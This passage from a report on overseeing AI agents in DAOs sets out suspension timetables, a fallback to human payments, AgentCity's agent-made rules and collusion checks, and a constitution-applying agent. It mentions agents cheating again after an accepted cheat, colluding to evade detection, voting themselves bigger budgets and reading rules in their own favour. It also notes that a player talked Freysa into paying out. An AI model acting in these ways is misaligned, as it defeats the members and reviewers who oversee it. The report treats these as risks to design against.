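| Who can stop the agent | Chance of a stop within an hour | Chance of a wrongful stop in a month |
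|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 97 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Any three reviewers together | 50 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |
| All members, by a week-long vote | None | Very low |

Wrongly stopping the agent for two days delays about 20 invoices, which people can pay by hand, while failing to stop it when necessary can cost 50,000 dollars a day, or 350,000 over a week-long vote if reviewers keep renewing its permission. Any one reviewer should therefore be able to stop the agent briefly, but keeping it stopped should require three reviewers.

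The power to stop an agent should not include the power to do anything else. Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 members who can change the network's code in an emergency. In autumn 2026, nine of them approved a temporary change that moved about $30 million in tokens linked to the Binance hack without the attacker's key. They then restored the original code and let the DAO vote on what to do with the money (Brooks, 2026, *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*). Leaving that decision to members was sensible, but the council could use the same power to move anyone's tokens. The example DAO's reviewers don't need that power to stop an agent from paying invoices.

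A reviewer could change the result of a vote by suspending the delegate agent. If a reviewer suspends the agent an hour before a close vote ends, its delegators have little time to vote themselves. The voting contract should therefore add three days to any open vote when somebody suspends the agent.

### A suspension procedure for the operator agent

The example DAO might adopt this timetable:

| Deadline | What happens |
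|---|---|
| At once | Any reviewer can stop the agent by publishing a reason and one piece of evidence, such as a payment or log entry. The contract blocks its key and cancels its queued payments. |
| 1 hour | The operating company disconnects the agent's other tools and saves its memory and logs. |
| 48 hours | The stop ends unless three reviewers vote to extend it. |
| 7 days | The company explains what happened, and the auditor reports on the log. |
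| 14 days | Three reviewers, not including the one who began the stop, can restore the agent. Otherwise the case goes to the members. |
| 30 days | If members have not voted to restore the agent, its admission ends. |

A longer stop requires stronger evidence. One odd payment is enough to stop an agent for 48 hours. Reviewers need to see a breach of the agent's rules, or a serious unanswered question about one, before they extend the stop to two weeks. Members should have the auditor's report before they end the agent's admission early.

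If a stop expires after 48 hours only because reviewers were absent, a dangerous agent could resume work. The spending permission limits this risk because it expires after three days without a check. Reviewers should also not be able to stop the agent again on the same evidence, or one of them could keep it off indefinitely.

If five payments are rejected in an hour, for example, it would be safer for the contract to alert the reviewers automatically than to stop the agent by itself. A fraudster could trigger an automatic stop by sending five invoices with altered bank details, which would shut down the DAO's payments.

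Suppose a reviewer notices the split invoice on Wednesday and stops the agent. Three reviewers extend the stop on Thursday. The company explains that the agent's instructions were to pay every invoice on its due date, and the auditor finds four more split payments. The company then corrects the instructions, and the DAO changes the contract so that it adds up all payments on the same invoice. Before restoring the agent, reviewers repeat the admission test with several large invoices added.

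The restored agent should start a new session, without its old conversation or saved notes. In Vaid's study, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The notes seem to have passed on little of the cheating, but the DAO can clear them with almost no effort.

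### Who takes over the work

While the agent is stopped, the two members who sign large payments can make the smaller ones too. Ten invoices a day, at ten minutes each, take them less than two hours. They need a current list of unpaid invoices, which the DAO has because suppliers send invoices to its own mailbox. They should also practise this once or twice a year, since a backup that nobody has used for 18 months may not work.

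If the delegate agent stops, its votes should return to the holders who delegated them. Passing the votes to another agent would give it power that those holders never chose to give it. If the adviser agent stops, voters need a notice that no summary is available, and perhaps a few more days to read the proposal.

An operating company can also close, leaving the DAO with no agent to restore. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* describes a rapid collapse of such services between September 2025 and March 2026. At the peak, more than 200 agents had operated on Event Horizon's platform. Each operating company should therefore leave a copy of its agent's instructions, tools and records with the auditor, so that a successor can take over. The successor would still have to go through admission. Delaware's draft would give an AIC's owner 30 days to appoint a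 new agent, which is little time to test one properly.

### What a suspended person is owed

A human member facing suspension should usually know the accusation, see the evidence and have a chance to answer before the DAO imposes a lasting penalty. Someone without a stake in the case should decide it, and the member should be able to appeal. House of Stake's code allows two weeks for a decision and two more for an appeal.

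Reviewers can stop the operator agent without first giving it a hearing, because it loses no income or legal right and its account of its own conduct is evidence to check, not a defence. But the operating company may lose its fee, and the delegate agent's holders may lose their chosen representative, so both are entitled to a hearing. The hearing can take place after the stop, because a brief stop does them little harm.

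The difference between people and agents is smaller when the people hold treasury keys. If a signer appears to have approved a false invoice, the DAO should block the signer's key at once, as an employer might suspend a cashier during an investigation. It shouldn't take away the signer's votes, which come with tokens the signer owns. It should keep the accusation private until somebody has checked it, because a false public accusation can ruin a person's reputation. But reviewers can publish their suspicions about an agent on the first day.

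A DAO can stop a personal agent as quickly as any other agent, provided the agent's owner can still vote by hand.

### Agents that write their own rules

Someone also has to be able to change the agent rules, and whoever can do that can undo every other safeguard. Two situations are a good test of any design. The first is when an agent or its operator gains from the change. For example, a company that charges a percentage of what its agent pays out may want the 50,000-dollar cap raised. The second is when most members don't vote.

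*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which agents make rules, software enforces them and humans judge disputes. The system has three levels of smart contract. Humans write the foundational contracts, which set the system's purpose and hard limits, and the procedural contracts, which set how rules are made. Agents cannot change either of these and write only the operational contracts, which divide up work and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards.

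To pass an operational contract, agents go through six steps:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal.
2. Agents discuss it for up to three rounds, after seeing data on past performance.
3. At least 60 per cent of agents vote, each ranking all the options. An option scores a point for each rival it beats head to head, and the highest score wins.
4. Software checks the winner against the humans' limits.
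5. A specialised agent turns it into a smart contract by filling in a template.
6. Software confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

Agents then bid for the work. Before anyone evaluates the result, the winning agent must post a hash of its records. If its behaviour differs too much from its usual pattern, software freezes the task. A human Override Panel can lift the freeze, amend the constitution or order penalties, which fall on the agent's owner.

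This protects the spending cap well if humans put the cap in a foundational contract. It works less well for operational rules, since agents that expect to do a job can vote to raise its budget or lower its quality standard. Other agents could outvote them, but agents aren't always critical voters. Fortune (2026) describes a simulated society of Claude agents in which proposals received 98 per cent approval. In societies of Gemini and Grok agents, agreement was about 55 to 85 per cent.

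AgentCity looks for collusion by comparing agents' rankings. One of its measures, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ all pairs.

Two agents that rank five options and disagree about only one of the ten pairs have a τ of (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8. A high τ may indicate collusion, but agents running the same model would often rank options alike without colluding. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection.

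### AgentCity's human judges

If the humans don't take part, automatic freezes still happen, and agents with poor results gradually get less work. But nobody can lift a mistaken freeze. The system also needs people to keep it solvent, since at its default settings it would pay out $98,700 a month and take in $51,000.

The Override Panel has at least five members, though Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Members put up a deposit and can't judge cases involving their own agents. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value at stake, and call such bribery economically irrational. But a briber who could take the whole amount would still profit. With seven members and 1 million dollars at stake, bribing five would cost about 714,000 dollars, leaving a profit of about 286,000 dollars.

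Ruan and Zhang plan to test the design on 200 agents over 200 rounds, under four levels of governance from none to the full system, with ten runs of each. Fifteen per cent of the agents would be adversarial from the start. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 more, including a voting bloc of five, and remove 20 of the best-rated agents. They predict that agents will complete more than 80 per cent of their projects' milestones under the full system and less than 40 per cent without governance.

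The April 2026 version of the paper reports no results from these experiments, only that pilots with five agents showed the set-up was feasible. A program with fixed rules will stand in for the human judges, so even good results wouldn't show whether real people would turn up or judge well.

A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), proposes sending disputes to a "Judicial DAO" before an agent does anything irreversible. A confirmed breach would cost the offender part of its deposit and lead to a new rule for every agent. But if members rarely vote on ordinary proposals, they may not turn up to judge disputes either. The design relies on the NETX token, so the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, has an interest in its adoption.

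### An agent that applies a plain-language constitution

Schneider used to think that communities needed to base their governance on predictable software, with parts that members could combine, such as a referendum or a random jury. He has reluctantly come to consider the opposite approach, in which each community would write a constitution in ordinary language and an AI agent with administrative powers would carry it out.

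The constitution could contain exact rules, such as the majority needed to amend it, and a description of the community's values. Members wouldn't need to program anything. The agent could also recognise a breach of the spirit of a rule. For example, if the constitution said that two people must approve every large purchase, a sensible agent would understand that splitting the invoice breaks this rule, even though the treasury contract did not detect it.

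Schneider sketches the proposal but doesn't test it. Its main weakness is that the agent may gain from a particular reading of the text. For example, if members may suspend the agent for "serious" errors under the constitution, the agent would decide which errors count as serious. Someone might also persuade the agent to accept a strange reading, as a player persuaded Freysa to release its prize money. Schneider suggests that a supermajority vote could override the agent, but this works only if the vote takes effect through a contract that the agent doesn't control.

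Such an agent can keep applying the constitution in daily business when members are absent. But overruling it takes a supermajority, which is hard to assemble when few people vote, so the agent would be hardest to overrule in communities where members were not monitoring it closely.

### Changes by human vote only

The simplest design lets only humans vote on changes to the agent rules. The example DAO already bars agents from these votes, so its agent can't vote itself a higher cap. The company that operates the agent could still buy tokens and vote for one, so anyone with a financial interest in the change should have to declare it. Undeclared agents could also vote despite the ban.

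Low turnout is the greater danger. Abracadabra, a DAO that issued a stablecoin, required votes from 3 billion of its tokens for a quorum. By October 2026 only about 1 billion existed, according to a proposal to close the project, and the former team members who held the keys to change the quorum could not be reached. The proposal announced a new quorum of 300 million. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that two addresses voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, and a wallet labelled as the project's treasury cast 296 million. The voting site still showed the proposal as rejected, but it had passed under its own terms.

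A DAO can avoid part of this by setting its quorum as a share of all existing tokens and not counting votes from its own treasury. It also has to decide what happens when too few people vote. If the old rules continue, an agent keeps its powers because nobody is paying attention, so it is safer for those powers to lapse.

| Design | If an agent gains from a change | If members don't turn up |
|---|---|---|
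| AgentCity | It can't change the humans' limits, but can vote on budgets and standards | Automatic freezes continue, but nobody corrects them |
| Constitutional agent | It may interpret the text in its own favour | It carries on, and members struggle to override it |
| Human votes only | It can't vote, but its operator might | No change passes, or a few holders decide |

The example DAO should keep human votes for the rules and borrow a little from the other designs. The adviser agent can draft amendments and point out unclear wording, and the treasury contract can enforce the limits. The amendment rule might be:

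Only human votes can change the agent rules. A change that gives an agent more power needs 4 million votes, three-quarters of them in favour, and takes effect after 14 days. A change that reduces an agent's power needs 1 million votes and a simple majority, and takes effect at once. All agents' powers end after a year unless members renew them.

The ten largest holders, who cast 3.4 million votes on the buyback, could not give an agent more power by themselves. If turnout among other members were the same as on the buyback, the ten would have 68 per cent of the vote, short of the three-quarters required. If nobody else voted, they would miss the quorum. A single holder with 2 million tokens could reduce an agent's powers in a week when few others voted, but people would then do the agent's work until more members came back to vote.
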